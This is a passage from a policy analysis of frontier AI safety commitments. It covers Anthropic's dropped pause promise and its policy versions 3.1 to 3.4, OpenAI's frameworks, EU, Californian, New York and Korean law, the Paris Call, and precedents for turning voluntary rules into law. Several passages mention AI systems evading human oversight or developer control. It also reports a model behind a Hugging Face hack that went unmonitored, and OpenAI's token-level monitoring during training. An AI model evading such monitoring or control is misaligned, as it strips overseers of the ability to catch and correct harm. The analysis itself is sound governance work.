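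Anthropic does not appear to have broken the pause rule while it was in force. It changed the policy through its own procedures, explained the main reasons at length and kept its existing safeguards. But a promise to stop is most valuable when stopping is hard, and Anthropic withdrew this one partly because it expected stopping to become harder. People who relied on the promise have good reason to feel misled.

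Williams and Freund were critical at first but became more positive. They think Anthropic could pause and fall behind, keep its promise to pause but use the footnote to avoid doing so, or drop the promise openly. They prefer the third option because the second would tempt the company to argue that its added risk was small. They had also doubted that Anthropic would really pause. But they worry that dropping the promise makes Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks, and that other companies will copy the weaker commitments without the new reports.

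They also point out that Anthropic could have promised to spend a minimum amount on its safety goals, or required the board to approve every release above a certain level of capability. Neither measure depends on what competitors do, so the collective action problem doesn't explain why Anthropic left them out.

The change is hard to reconcile with the Seoul commitments, which Anthropic lists among its voluntary undertakings, because paragraph IV's promise to stop makes no exception for careless rivals. Anthropic can reply that the Seoul preamble allows approaches to evolve and that the company explained the change publicly. But Williams and Freund found no stated reason why version 3.0 no longer covers nuclear and radiological weapons or mentions cyber operations, which the old policy had under assessment.

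### Versions 3.1 to 3.4

Anthropic revised the policy four more times in just over four months, according to the changelog in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026). Version 3.4 was still current in mid-November 2026.

| Version | Date | Main changes |
|---|---|---|
| 3.1 | 2 April | Clearer threshold for automated research; Anthropic may pause even when the policy doesn't require it |
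| 3.2 | 29 April | The Long-Term Benefit Trust can request outside reviews and must approve the reviewers |
| 3.3 | 26 May | New threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons |
| 3.4 | 8 July | Revised threshold for automated research; fewer staff see unredacted Risk Reports; Anthropic must disclose that it has made redactions |

In version 3.1, Anthropic added that it would "strongly consider pausing" in cases its delay commitments did not cover. This answered some of the criticism in tone, but it does not require Anthropic to pause. The change in version 3.2 matters more because it lets a body other than management order a review that the policy would not otherwise require.

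Version 3.3 made the weapons threshold more specific. Previously, a model met the threshold if it significantly helped a capable team. It must now replace the expertise of one of perhaps a few hundred leading specialists, so that a well-funded team could make and use a new weapon without recruiting such a specialist.

The threshold for automated research kept changing because it was hard to define. Under version 3.4 of Anthropic's framework, a model reaches the threshold if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times their cost. The threshold is also reached if AI progress doubles in speed, probably because of automation, in a way that seems likely to lead to further acceleration.

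Anthropic's second test requires progress to be twice as fast as the company would expect without significant help from AI, and twice as fast as the fastest sustained progress it has seen without such help. Suppose a chip shortage would have halved the speed of progress, but research done by AI made up the whole loss. Progress would be twice as fast as expected without AI but no faster than before, so the model would not meet the test. Anthropic reasons that such a trend might continue without accelerating. But the same threshold triggers compulsory outside review and both promises to delay, so defining it more narrowly postpones all three.

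Version 3.4 also weakened an internal check. Under version 3.0, all staff with regular clearance could read the full Risk Reports and object if the public version left out too much. Now Anthropic has to show the full reports to only 200 employees, and the others get a lightly redacted copy. Anthropic made the change to protect highly sensitive information as the company grew. That is a reasonable aim, and a secret shared by 200 people would still be hard to keep from the public.

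### Does the code still require Anthropic to stop?

Anthropic said in July 2025 that it intended to sign the code, and the Commission lists it as a signatory. Measure 4.2, the code's rule on holding back dangerous models, therefore still applied to Anthropic when it dropped its voluntary pause.

| | Responsible Scaling Policy 2.2 | Responsible Scaling Policy 3.4 | Measure 4.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can Anthropic proceed if it finds a risk unacceptable? | No, unless it uses the clause on rivals | Possibly, if it concludes that the benefits justify the risk | No |
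| Who decides what is acceptable? | Anthropic | Anthropic | Anthropic, which must justify its criteria to the AI Office |
| Who can change the rule? | Anthropic | Anthropic | The AI Office, by updating the code |
| Where does it apply? | Everywhere | Everywhere | To models that reach the EU market |
| Who can enforce it? | Anthropic | Anthropic | The Commission, if the failure also breaches the AI Act |

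As written, Measure 4.2, which Anthropic can't rewrite, is as strict as the promise the company dropped. If Anthropic concluded in its Model Report that a new model's risks were unacceptable but sold it in the EU anyway, the Commission could use its powers under the AI Act, which include fines and recalls. Nobody outside Anthropic had such powers to enforce the old policy.

The word "acceptable" is the weak point, because Anthropic could write criteria under which a risk is acceptable if rivals' models already pose it. The AI Office has said that companies should use such reasoning only in exceptional circumstances, but Anthropic revised its whole policy because it thought those circumstances were likely. If several developers are in a close race for years, the AI Office will have to decide whether circumstances that last that long still count as exceptional.

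Anthropic has promised to acknowledge in its Risk Reports when a model poses significant risks in absolute terms, even if it adds little to the danger from other models. An AI Office official could compare that statement with the Model Report and ask why the same risk was acceptable in Europe. This gives Anthropic a reason to word its public reports cautiously, which would undermine the candour that was supposed to make up for dropping its commitment to pause.

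Anthropic could also keep a dangerous model off the European market and use it in California. Its old promise to pause covered that case, because it applied to training as well as release. It is disputed whether the AI Act covers it too. The code is therefore a fairly good substitute for the promise when products are sold in Europe, but a poor one for models that Anthropic uses only to build its next models.

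### OpenAI's framework for regulators

On 28 May 2026, OpenAI published a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to show how it meets the code and California's law, instead of rewriting its voluntary policy to fit the code. The new document differs in important ways from the older Preparedness Framework, which OpenAI (2026) described in the announcement as still the foundation of its approach.

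| | Preparedness Framework | Frontier Governance Framework |
|---|---|---|
| Severe harm | Thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage | Includes more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from one incident |
| Manipulation | Not tracked | Covered, but without defined tiers |
| Loss of control | A threshold for AI that improves itself | Three tiers, mostly exploratory |
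| Careless rivals | OpenAI may lower its safeguards | No such clause |

A year after OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion, the code made it write about manipulation again, though only briefly. The code requires measurable tiers for all four compulsory risks, but OpenAI has published none for manipulation, arguing that monitoring after release works better than testing a model beforehand. The full version of its framework at the AI Office may contain more.

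OpenAI's framework is also weaker than the code in other ways. OpenAI "may" bring in outside evaluators, whereas the code requires them by default. The framework covers models that OpenAI has released, but it covers internal models only when there is a risk that they will get round human oversight. Measure 4.2 of the code covers all internal use of a model that the code applies to.

For cyberattacks and for biological and chemical weapons, the top two tiers in OpenAI's document for regulators largely repeat the High and Critical levels of its Preparedness Framework. This overlap caused a problem within months. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September 2026, announced that the company's new model was the first to reach the Critical level for cybersecurity, which closely matches the document's highest cyber tier. Since the code requires at least one tier above any that a company's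 models have reached, OpenAI would need to add a fourth.

### OpenAI's pause and the planned rewrite

Astra also tested the voluntary framework. Under the 2025 version, OpenAI must have safeguards in place during development, not only before release, once a model reaches Critical. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI paused work on Astra when it found that the model might have reached that level. The pause is roughly what the designers of the if-then idea intended. It also weakens the argument that stopping would do a leading company too much harm, although a pause of weeks does much less harm than the open-ended one that Anthropic had in mind.

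On 18 August OpenAI announced that it would rewrite its Preparedness Framework because the framework no longer suited the systems the company was building. Astra and the Hugging Face hack in July prompted the decision. OpenAI had not been monitoring the model responsible for the hack because, according to its chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, it had underestimated what the model could do.

OpenAI now requires monitoring whenever it uses reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error, on its most capable models. The monitoring system checks every token (a word or part of a word) that a model processes and is meant to raise an alarm within 30 minutes of worrying activity. Constantin estimates that this requires about 20% more computing. OpenAI also paused around two weeks of training for models it planned to release. It was also tightening controls on its research systems and had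 put its largest planned training run on hold, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026).

The rules that followed concern training, which most frameworks had given little attention. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, dated 28 September, argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run. Ideally this would be a safety case, an evidence-based argument about risk of the kind used in aviation and nuclear power. But OpenAI called safety cases an "aspirational north star" and was still working on a framework to codify the practice. By 18 November, when it published *Managing frontier AI risk*, OpenAI required a review before a model moved from research to use by staff, and another before release.

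These reviews happen earlier than the code demands, since it doesn't require a full assessment until a model goes on sale. However, OpenAI introduced them after an accident and can still change them as it likes.

### Two documents for two audiences

Anthropic had separated its legal and voluntary documents before OpenAI did. On 19 December 2025 it published a Frontier Compliance Framework for California's AI safety law. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025) reported that Anthropic was the first major AI company to explain how it would comply. Anthropic later wrote that this framework was also part of how it addressed the EU code.

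The division helps explain why Anthropic could narrow its voluntary policy so freely. The company dropped cyberattacks and nuclear risks from its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026, but its compliance framework covers both, according to Bloomberg Government. For these two risks, that reverses the earlier pattern, in which voluntary policies covered things that the law did not.

There are good reasons to keep the documents separate, since the laws and the companies define catastrophic risk differently, and a company may want to try a new safety measure without making it a legal obligation. The public also benefits because California requires developers to publish a framework, which lets Europeans read documents that the code might have left confidential.

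As a result, each document covers only part of what a company has committed to. Someone who read only OpenAI's Preparedness Framework would conclude that the company does not track manipulation, although its Frontier Governance Framework indicates that it does. Watchdogs could miss a legal commitment if they score only the voluntary policies, or a dropped promise like Anthropic's if they score only the compliance documents. Even someone who reads both will not see everything, because OpenAI describes its public document as a summary of the framework it maintains under the code.

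## What other governments made of the Seoul commitments

California's law on frontier AI, SB 53, is one reason Anthropic and OpenAI now write separate documents for regulators. New York and South Korea have also passed laws covering the most powerful models. Britain, which hosted the Seoul summit with South Korea, announced plans for a similar law in 2024 but had not passed one by December 2026.

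### Britain's missing bill

Britain's Labour Party, which won the July 2024 election, had promised in its manifesto "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models" (quoted in IAPP's *King's Speech signals diffuse UK digital policy agenda but no AI bill*). In January 2025, the technology department (DSIT) promised "highly targeted legislation" that would build on the voluntary commitments made at Bletchley and Seoul and strengthen the AI Safety Institute. It made this promise in *Government response to the Call for Views* (2025), a paper on AI and cyber security, where it also argued that a law would help growth by reducing uncertainty for developers.

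The first version of the bill would have required companies to submit large language models for evaluation, according to Tech Monitor's *UK defers AI regulation bill*. That requirement would have given the institute the access that some developers had reportedly withheld after Bletchley. But Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, postponed the bill and widened it to include copyright. Ministers were expected to introduce it after the next King's Speech, in which the government sets out its plans for new laws. That speech, in May 2026, did not mention an AI bill (DLA Piper, *UK The King's Speech 2026 cybersecurity at the forefront*, 2026).

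Ministers then turned to an existing bill, the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which mainly covers essential services such as hospitals and utilities. In the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026), published on 12 October, the government said it would consider using the bill to deal with AI systems that evade human control and to identify near misses. Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, also told companies, "if you cannot adequately control the risks, do not release the system". This was still only a request, close to the promise in paragraph IV of the Seoul commitments.

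A week later the government tabled an amendment on AI cyber security incidents, leaving the details to secondary legislation, according to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, a critical opinion piece, argues that the amendment would go much further, letting officials inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, make them test their models and penalise those that refuse. A developer could come within the bill's scope as a "critical supplier" if, for example, an energy company used its model. On this reading, Britain would gain real power over frontier developers, but that power would depend on who uses a model rather than what the model can do. The bill had not become law by the end of November.

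A parliamentary committee thought much more was needed. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026), published on 18 November, found that Britain had no legislative framework for frontier AI safety and listed ten gaps. They include:

- no definition of acceptable risk
- no legal power to get access to models
- no independent check on companies' safety claims
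- no compulsory incident reports
- no power to stop a release

Critics had made several of the same complaints about the Seoul commitments in May 2024. The committee praised the AI Security Institute's work but pointed out that the institute is not a regulator. It depends on companies' cooperation and can't make a company act if it and the company disagree about whether a model is safe.

British Prime Minister Andy Burnham wants international agreement on AI first. On 30 November he proposed a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety, which Britain would try to agree with the other G20 countries during its 2027 presidency. Its four aims are human control of AI, openness about risks and incidents, independent checks on developers, and AI that benefits the public (Prime Minister's Office, *Prime Minister Andy Burnham*, 2026). The summit is not until November 2027, and the government has no timetable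 for a British law (Business Quarter, *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation*, 2026).

The delay is hard to reconcile with the government's own warnings. Burnham, citing a letter from the AI Security Institute, told MPs that AI might advance faster than people's ability to control it. The institute also wrote that there was "no reliable evidence" that current safety techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems (The Straits Times, *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*, 2026).

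Jonathan Reynolds, the business secretary, gave the main argument for waiting when he rejected a law requiring independent tests. Most frontier developers are in the United States and China, and he warned that Britain could lose access to their technology if it acted alone, according to Business Quarter's *Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing* (2026). Some evidence suggests that access is a problem. Smith cites GovAI research which found that companies had delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in Britain compared with the United States, and 11% in the EU. But Britain had no frontier AI law, so other things must also cause delays. If the AI Act explains the whole difference between Britain and the EU, it affected about 4% of releases.

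### California's public frameworks

California's SB 53, which took effect on 1 January 2026, imposes a central duty very close to the main Seoul promise. In the passage quoted by METR, a large developer must "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a framework for its frontier models. The idea did not come only from Seoul, because California's legislature had been debating an earlier safety bill, SB 1047, since February 2024, before the Seoul summit.

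The law covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's threshold, and requires their developers to have a safety framework if their annual revenue is above $500 million. It defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve weapons of mass destruction, certain crimes or cyberattacks committed by a model without meaningful human oversight, or a model evading its developer's control. The definition does not include mass manipulation, one of the four risks that the EU code requires developers to assess.

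A framework must cover much of what companies promised in Seoul: thresholds, safeguards, security for unreleased weights, the use of outside evaluators and internal governance. It must also cover risks from models that a company uses only internally, which the Seoul text did not clearly include. As in Seoul, each company sets its own thresholds and can change them. Within 30 days of a material change, it must publish the new version and its reasons, whereas the Seoul commitments require companies to explain changes but set no deadline.

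California also made it a violation for a developer to break its own framework. Suppose Tamarisk, the invented developer, promises in its framework to test every model for help with biological weapons and then releases Heron without testing it. California's attorney general could seek a civil penalty of up to $1 million, even if Heron turned out to be harmless, whereas a breach of the EU code alone carries no fine. The California penalty also applies if Tamarisk makes a materially false claim that it followed its framework.

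This approach is weak because it can punish a company only for breaking promises it chose to make, which gives the company a reason to promise little. OpenAI, for instance, could hardly break its promise that it "may" bring in outside evaluators. A penalty of $1 million would also do little to deter a company with billions in revenue.

California and the EU let different people check a company's work. Anyone can read a Californian framework and notice that a company has dropped a promise. Each company must also publish a report on every new frontier model, summarizing its risk assessments and the extent of outside evaluators' involvement. State officials receive reports of critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days, and summaries of the risks from internal use. But they don't automatically get anything like the EU's Model Report, so officials in Brussels are better placed to judge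 whether a company did the work well.

### New York and South Korea

New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. The legislature's original version would have banned the release of a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Hochul negotiated amendments that removed the ban and brought the law close to California's, requiring developers to publish a framework and follow it. New York's law is stricter on incidents, which companies must report within 72 hours, and it creates an office in the state's financial regulator to oversee developers.

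South Korea's AI Basic Act has applied since 22 January 2026. Most of it covers other subjects, such as labelling AI-generated content and AI used in sensitive areas like healthcare. One article covers the most powerful models, and the government set its threshold at 10²⁶ operations. Developers of these models must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout a model's life cycle, set up a system to monitor and respond to safety incidents, and send the results to the science ministry. They do not have to publish a framework. These rules are closer to the EU's approach than to California's, but the penalties are very small, and the government announced it would not impose fines for at least the first year.

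The table shows what would happen if Tamarisk skipped its promised test in each place.

| | Who sees Tamarisk's plans or results | Is breaking its own framework a violation in itself? | Highest fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | The public | Yes | $1 million per violation |
| New York, from 2027 | The public | Yes | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| South Korea | The science ministry | No, but the ministry can order Tamarisk to correct a breach of the law | 30 million won (about $20,000) for ignoring the order |
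| EU | The AI Office | No, the Commission must show a breach of the AI Act | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

### The Paris Call of November 2026

While these laws were coming into force, some governments and companies went back to voluntary promises. President Emmanuel Macron hosted a meeting on 9 November 2026 that produced the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) names the Seoul commitments among the efforts that had "laid the groundwork" for it.

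Official lists of the Paris declaration's signatories differ. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) names six countries (Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway) and ten companies, and says others could still join. A day later, Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) added Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone but left out one company, Sakana AI. The nine companies on both lists are Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and Synthesia.

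Of these companies, only Anthropic, Cohere, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI had signed the Seoul commitments. All five had also signed the EU code, so the Paris Call adds little for their European business. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign, although the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, took part in the discussions. South Korea is on neither list.

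Developers will "support the evaluation of models by qualified independent evaluators", but only where this is appropriate, proportionate to the risk and consistent with existing practices, so a company that already uses no outside evaluators could argue that it is keeping its promise. In a firmer passage, all signatories commit to comply strictly with safety standards that national authorities have "established or recognized", under the oversight of those authorities and with independent evaluation. This promise means little in a country that has no such standards.

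The Paris Call goes further than the Seoul commitments in some respects. Developers promise mechanisms for shutting down models within their control, including during training and internal use, which is the "kill switch" missing from the Seoul text. Signatories also agree to publish the non-sensitive results of their evaluations in a standard format, which would make companies easier to compare. Governments promise confidential channels for whistleblowers, and all sides promise to share information about serious incidents.

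The Paris Call contains no risk thresholds and doesn't state when a company must use its shutdown mechanism. A developer could build one and still knowingly leave a very dangerous model running without breaking the Call. The Call also has no deadline, monitor or penalty, and no request that companies publish a safety framework. CeSIA, a French AI safety group, criticised its lack of enforcement. The Seoul commitments weren't enforceable either, but they included a deadline and a promise to stop.

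### Which Seoul promises became law

The table compares the Seoul promises with the four laws. "Code only" means the promise appears in the EU's voluntary code but not in the AI Act.

| Seoul promise | EU | California | New York | South Korea |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assess severe risks (I) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Reduce those risks (III) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Protect model weights (III) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Not explicitly |
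| Set risk thresholds (II) | Code only | Yes | Yes | No |
| Explain the role of outsiders (VIII) | Code only | Yes | Yes | No |
| Publish a safety framework (preamble) | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Hold back a model that is too dangerous (IV) | Code only | No | No | No |
| Seek home governments' views on thresholds (II) | No | No | No | No |

All four laws require companies to assess and reduce severe risks, and the promises to do so were also the least controversial ones made in Seoul. The EU requires this too, but it is unusual in leaving so much of the detail to a voluntary code. The two American states' laws are closest to the Seoul text because they turned the promise to publish a framework into a legal duty.

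None of the four laws contains the promise to hold back a model that is too dangerous. New York's legislature came closest with a ban on releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk, but the ban was dropped in negotiations. The EU and South Korea let officials order a company to act, but don't require the company to hold back a dangerous model on its own initiative. In California, a company that writes such a rule into its framework has to follow it, but it can also delete the rule and wait up to 30 days before telling the public why.

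The Seoul commitments did not mention incident reporting, but the EU, California and New York all require it, and Britain has started to legislate on it.

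## When voluntary rules become binding law: theory and precedents

Governments had been turning voluntary promises into law long before the Seoul commitments, with mixed results. Lawyers call this process hardening. A soft-law rule hardens when it becomes more binding, more precise or enforceable by a third party.

### Obligation, precision and delegation

Abbott, Keohane and colleagues (2000), in *The Concept of Legalization*, rate rules on three dimensions:

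- obligation: whether a rule legally binds the people or states it covers
- precision: how clearly it defines what they must, may or must not do
- delegation: how much authority a third party, such as a court or regulator, has to interpret and apply it

Each dimension is a matter of degree, and a rule can score high on one and low on another. The Helsinki Final Act of 1975, an agreement between Western and Eastern bloc states, was moderately precise but explicitly not binding. The 1963 treaty against nuclear tests in the atmosphere is binding and quite precise, but it gives almost no authority to anyone except its member states.

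Abbott and colleagues give the most weight to obligation and the least to precision, because a vague rule can work well if someone has the authority to interpret it. Drivers know in advance what a ban on driving faster than 50 miles per hour allows, whereas a ban on reckless driving requires a court to decide afterwards what counts as reckless, and its decisions gradually make the rule clearer. Without such an authority, those whom a vague rule is meant to restrain usually interpret it themselves, as a Seoul signatory does when it decides whether a risk is "intolerable".

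The scale does not measure how strict a rule is or whether anyone obeys it, so a binding law can demand less than the voluntary pledge it replaces. For example, if most people already drive at 50, a legal limit of 55 won't slow them down, but a sign asking them to drive slowly might.

Abbott and colleagues designed the scale mainly for agreements between states, which have no legislature above them. Companies are subject to legislatures, so a government could replace even a very soft company pledge with a law.

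### Why people choose soft law

Kenneth Abbott and Duncan Snidal, two of the scale's creators, have also studied why states often prefer soft law. Shaffer and Pollack (2010), in *Hard vs. Soft Law*, summarise their explanations and those of other scholars. Hard law makes a promise more credible because breaking it has worse consequences. It suits parties that have much to gain from cooperation but strong temptations to cheat. However, it takes longer to negotiate, is harder to change and takes more control away from governments. Soft law is more attractive when there are many parties, the facts are uncertain, the subject is politically sensitive or some parties would gain much more than others.

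Most of these conditions held in Seoul. The sixteen original signatories came from six countries, some of them rivals, and nobody had reliable tests for these risks. Soft law can also be more ambitious, since parties will promise more if they don't have to worry about enforcement. That may help explain why companies promised in Seoul to give up a model that was too dangerous, while none of the laws passed since contains such a rule.

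The temptation to cheat, however, is a reason to choose hard law. Anthropic dropped its promise to pause largely because it expected careless rivals to carry on, and hard law is supposed to solve that kind of problem. The theory therefore explains why the companies began with a pledge better than it explains why a pledge would be enough.

Abbott and Snidal describe three routes to closer cooperation. A general agreement can gain detail, an agreement among a few states can gain members, and a non-binding agreement can lead to a binding one. But they think soft law is often preferable in its own right, so a pledge that never becomes law has not necessarily failed.

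### When soft and hard law compete

Shaffer and Pollack argue that people also use soft and hard law to undermine each other, which they say earlier scholars missed by treating the two only as alternatives or complements. Their main example is the US-EU dispute over genetically modified food, in which both sides used hard and soft law in opposition to each other.

Shaffer and Pollack trace conflicts between soft and hard law to disagreements over who should bear the burden of cooperation. Many scholars model international agreements as a prisoner's dilemma, in which everyone would benefit from the same deal but each party is tempted to cheat. Monitoring and penalties can solve that problem, but they help much less when two powers each want their own rules to become the common standard, so that the other has to adjust. Shaffer and Pollack expect soft and hard law to support each other when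 powerful states agree, and to clash when they don't. A clash can lead states to bargain over soft rules as fiercely as if they were binding, and can make hard rules less certain.

A race between frontier AI developers resembles a prisoner's dilemma, since all of them might be safer if everyone slowed down, but each gains by continuing. The argument over the EU code is more about who has to adjust, because most of the affected companies are American.

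France, Germany and Italy had proposed codes of conduct (soft law) instead of binding rules (hard law) for AI models. The EU adopted binding rules anyway and used codes to fill in the details.

### The carmakers' pledge of 1998

In March 1998 ACEA, the European carmakers' association, promised to cut the average CO2 emissions of its members' new cars to 140 grams per kilometre by 2008. That was 25% below the 1995 level of 186 grams, according to DieselNet's *EU*, a reference page on the agreements. The Japanese and Korean associations promised the same average by 2009. Each target applied to an association as a whole, so one carmaker could do little and rely on the others.

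ACEA beat its 2003 target of 165 to 170 grams, reaching 162.5, according to figures in the European Commission's *Progress report on implementation of the Community’s integrated approach* (2010). It then needed to cut about 4.5 grams a year to meet the final target, but averaged only about 1.4 until 2007. In 2008 its members' cars averaged 152.3 grams, so ACEA had made almost three-quarters of the promised cut. The Japanese and Korean associations came within 3 grams of their targets in 2009, helped by a recession that changed what people bought.

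In February 2007, before the deadline had passed, the Commission announced that it would propose binding limits. Transport & Environment's *How Clean are Europe's Cars?* (2009), a campaign group's report, argues that the pledge was clearly failing by 2006 and that this inspired the law. IEEP's *CO2 from passenger cars* (2022), a policy institute's guide, also links the limits to the failure of the voluntary agreement. The official explanation in the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EC) No 443/2009* (2009) differs slightly. It acknowledges progress towards 140 grams but warns that the EU would miss its own goal of 120 grams by 2012 without further measures. Either way, officials had yearly figures that showed how far behind the industry was.

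The regulation set an average of 130 grams and gave each manufacturer its own target, adjusted for the weight of its cars. Until 2018, a manufacturer that missed its target had to pay €5 per car for the first gram over the limit, €15 for the second, €25 for the third and €95 for each gram after that. A company that missed by 4 grams on a million cars would owe €140 million. From 2019, every gram over the limit cost €95 per car, so the same miss would cost €380 million.

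The law was much harder than the pledge but not very strict at first. In 2012 manufacturers had to count only the best-performing 65% of their cars towards the target, and the Commission found that the industry as a whole had already met that requirement in 2009. The target did not cover all new cars until 2015.

Lawmakers later tightened the rules and then began to loosen them. In 2023 the EU agreed to effectively end sales of new petrol and diesel cars by 2035. In December 2025 the Commission proposed a 90% cut in emissions by then instead of 100%, as Padeanu reports in *EU Moves Closer To Keeping Gas Cars Alive After 2035*. On 4 November 2026 the European Parliament's environment committee voted by 48 to 30 for an 87.5% cut, according to The Brussels Times' *EU lawmakers scale back 2035 car CO2 reduction targets amid industry pressure* (2026). The vote settled only a negotiating position.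 It followed heavy pressure from the car industry and national governments, according to Euronews' *MEPs back further weakening of 2035 car emissions targets* (2026).

### The disinformation code

Online platforms and other companies agreed on a voluntary EU code against disinformation in 2018. They strengthened it in 2022, aiming for official recognition under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms (European Commission, *Code of Practice on Disinformation*). In January 2025 the signatories, including Google, Meta, Microsoft and TikTok, submitted the documents for recognition. The Commission and a board of national regulators approved the recognition on 13 February (European Commission, *Commission endorses the integration of the voluntary Code of Practice on Disinformation*, 2025).

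The change took effect on 1 July 2025. Independent auditors now check each year whether signatories keep their commitments. The European Commission treats the code as a benchmark for Article 35 of the Act, which requires very large platforms to reduce systemic risks. According to EUbusiness, full adherence may count as an appropriate way to reduce those risks. In *The EU's Code of Practice on Disinformation*, Jahangir (2025) considers the change strategic rather than procedural.

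Seven years after the first version of the code, its signatories still had to put "Structural Indicators" into practice, according to IRIS Legal Observations' *Commission and EBDS endorse the integration of the Code of Practice* (2025). These indicators are meant to show whether the code is working.

All the major platforms except X took part, according to Agence Europe's *Code of Practice on Disinformation becomes an integral part*. X, then called Twitter, had left the code in May 2023 and no longer had to keep its commitments, but the Digital Services Act still applied to it. Meta is in much the same position under the AI Act, although it never signed the AI code.

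The EU's disinformation code is the closest precedent for the AI code, because in both cases a law sets a broad duty and a voluntary code supplies the detail. But companies had four years of experience with the disinformation code before the EU adopted the Digital Services Act, whereas work on the AI code began only after the AI Act was finished. The disinformation code also has stronger checks, because the AI code requires outside evaluators to test models but not an independent yearly audit of whether a company keeps its commitments.

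### Corporate due diligence

In 2011 the UN Human Rights Council endorsed the Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights. Under them, companies should look for human rights abuses in their operations and supply chains, try to prevent them and explain what they have done. The principles created no new legal duties, but France (2017) and Germany (2021) passed laws based on similar ideas.

EU ministers approved a due diligence directive on 24 May 2024, three days after they adopted the AI Act. It covered EU companies with more than 1,000 employees and a worldwide turnover above €450 million. In February 2025 the Commission proposed cutting it back to reduce the burden on business. The EU postponed the directive and then, in early 2026, limited it to companies with more than 5,000 employees and a turnover above €1.5 billion. Lawmakers also removed the duty to adopt a climate plan and the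 common EU rules on civil liability, which would have helped victims sue. Companies still covered have until 2029 to comply.

The principles became an EU directive after 13 years. Less than two years later, the EU cut the directive back, before any company had to comply with it. Some large companies had asked the Commission not to change the law, partly because they had already begun preparing for it.

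### What helped the rules harden

In all three cases, the pledge became enforceable only when a legislature passed a law. The Commission had formally recognised the carmakers' promise in 1999, but recognition did not allow it to fine them for missing the 140-gram target.

A law also needs someone who can check compliance. This was fairly easy for cars. National authorities already recorded each new car and a formula set the penalty, so a small team could do the calculations. The AI Office has to judge whether a company tested its model properly and whether the remaining risk is acceptable, so its shortage of staff is a much bigger weakness.

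Visible failure helped most to bring about a law in the case of cars, where anyone could see the gap between 152.3 and 140, and the trend was clear before the deadline. Outsiders could count how many Seoul signatories had published a safety framework. They could not tell whether those companies were keeping risks below their thresholds, and a pledge that vague can fail without producing the kind of evidence that leads to a law.

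Finally, companies may support a law so that their rivals face the same costs. The evidence for this is weaker. Some companies defended the due diligence directive, but they could not stop the cuts. In AI, Anthropic recommends stricter safeguards for the whole industry than it will promise to adopt alone, which gives it a reason to want binding rules. Meta's refusal to sign the code shows that not all developers share this view.

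Three cases can't prove that any of these conditions is necessary. All three ended in EU law, so they also provide little evidence about the many pledges that never became binding.

### How hardening goes wrong

One danger is that companies write the standard they are later held to. The platforms agreed on the disinformation code as self-regulation, and the Commission then made it a benchmark for compliance. Companies know that commitments they write themselves are workable, but they have little reason to promise anything difficult. The danger is smaller for the AI code because independent experts wrote it, although they borrowed much from companies' own frameworks.

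The other danger is that a law can be weakened after it passes. Many companies were dropped from the due diligence directive before it took effect, and the target for cars was challenged long after the industry had accepted binding limits. The change in the car target would hardly register on the scale by Abbott and colleagues, because a cut of 87.5% is just as binding and precise as one of 100%.

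### Scoring the Seoul commitments and the EU code

The scores below apply the indicators that Abbott and colleagues suggest for each dimension. The scoring involves some judgement, since parts of the same text would score differently.

| | Obligation | Precision | Delegation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seoul commitments | Low: voluntary, with many conditions | Low: one clear deadline, otherwise broad discretion | None |
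| EU code alone | Low: companies can leave, and a breach alone brings no fine | Moderate: exact procedures but no common limit on risk | Moderate: the AI Office reads documents and guides interpretation |
| EU code with Article 55 | High: every provider has a legal duty | Moderate: the code fills in a vague duty | High: the Commission can inspect, give orders and impose fines |

Abbott and colleagues describe eight categories and put the G7 in the lowest, where the Seoul commitments also belong. The main exception is the promise to publish a framework by the Paris summit, because it was precise enough for outsiders to name the companies that had missed it.

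On its own, the code resembles Agenda 21, the UN's 1992 plan for sustainable development, which was detailed but not binding and relied on fairly weak agencies. The code could have become more binding if the Commission had kept its power to give it general validity across the EU.

Together, the code and Article 55 are closer to the EU's early competition rules, which banned agreements that distorted competition but did not list every kind. Officials and judges worked out the details over the following decades. The AI Act could develop the same way, but until the Commission decides some cases, companies will largely determine what "acceptable" risk means. Article 55 is just as binding on companies that haven't signed the code, such as Meta, but their duty is less precise.

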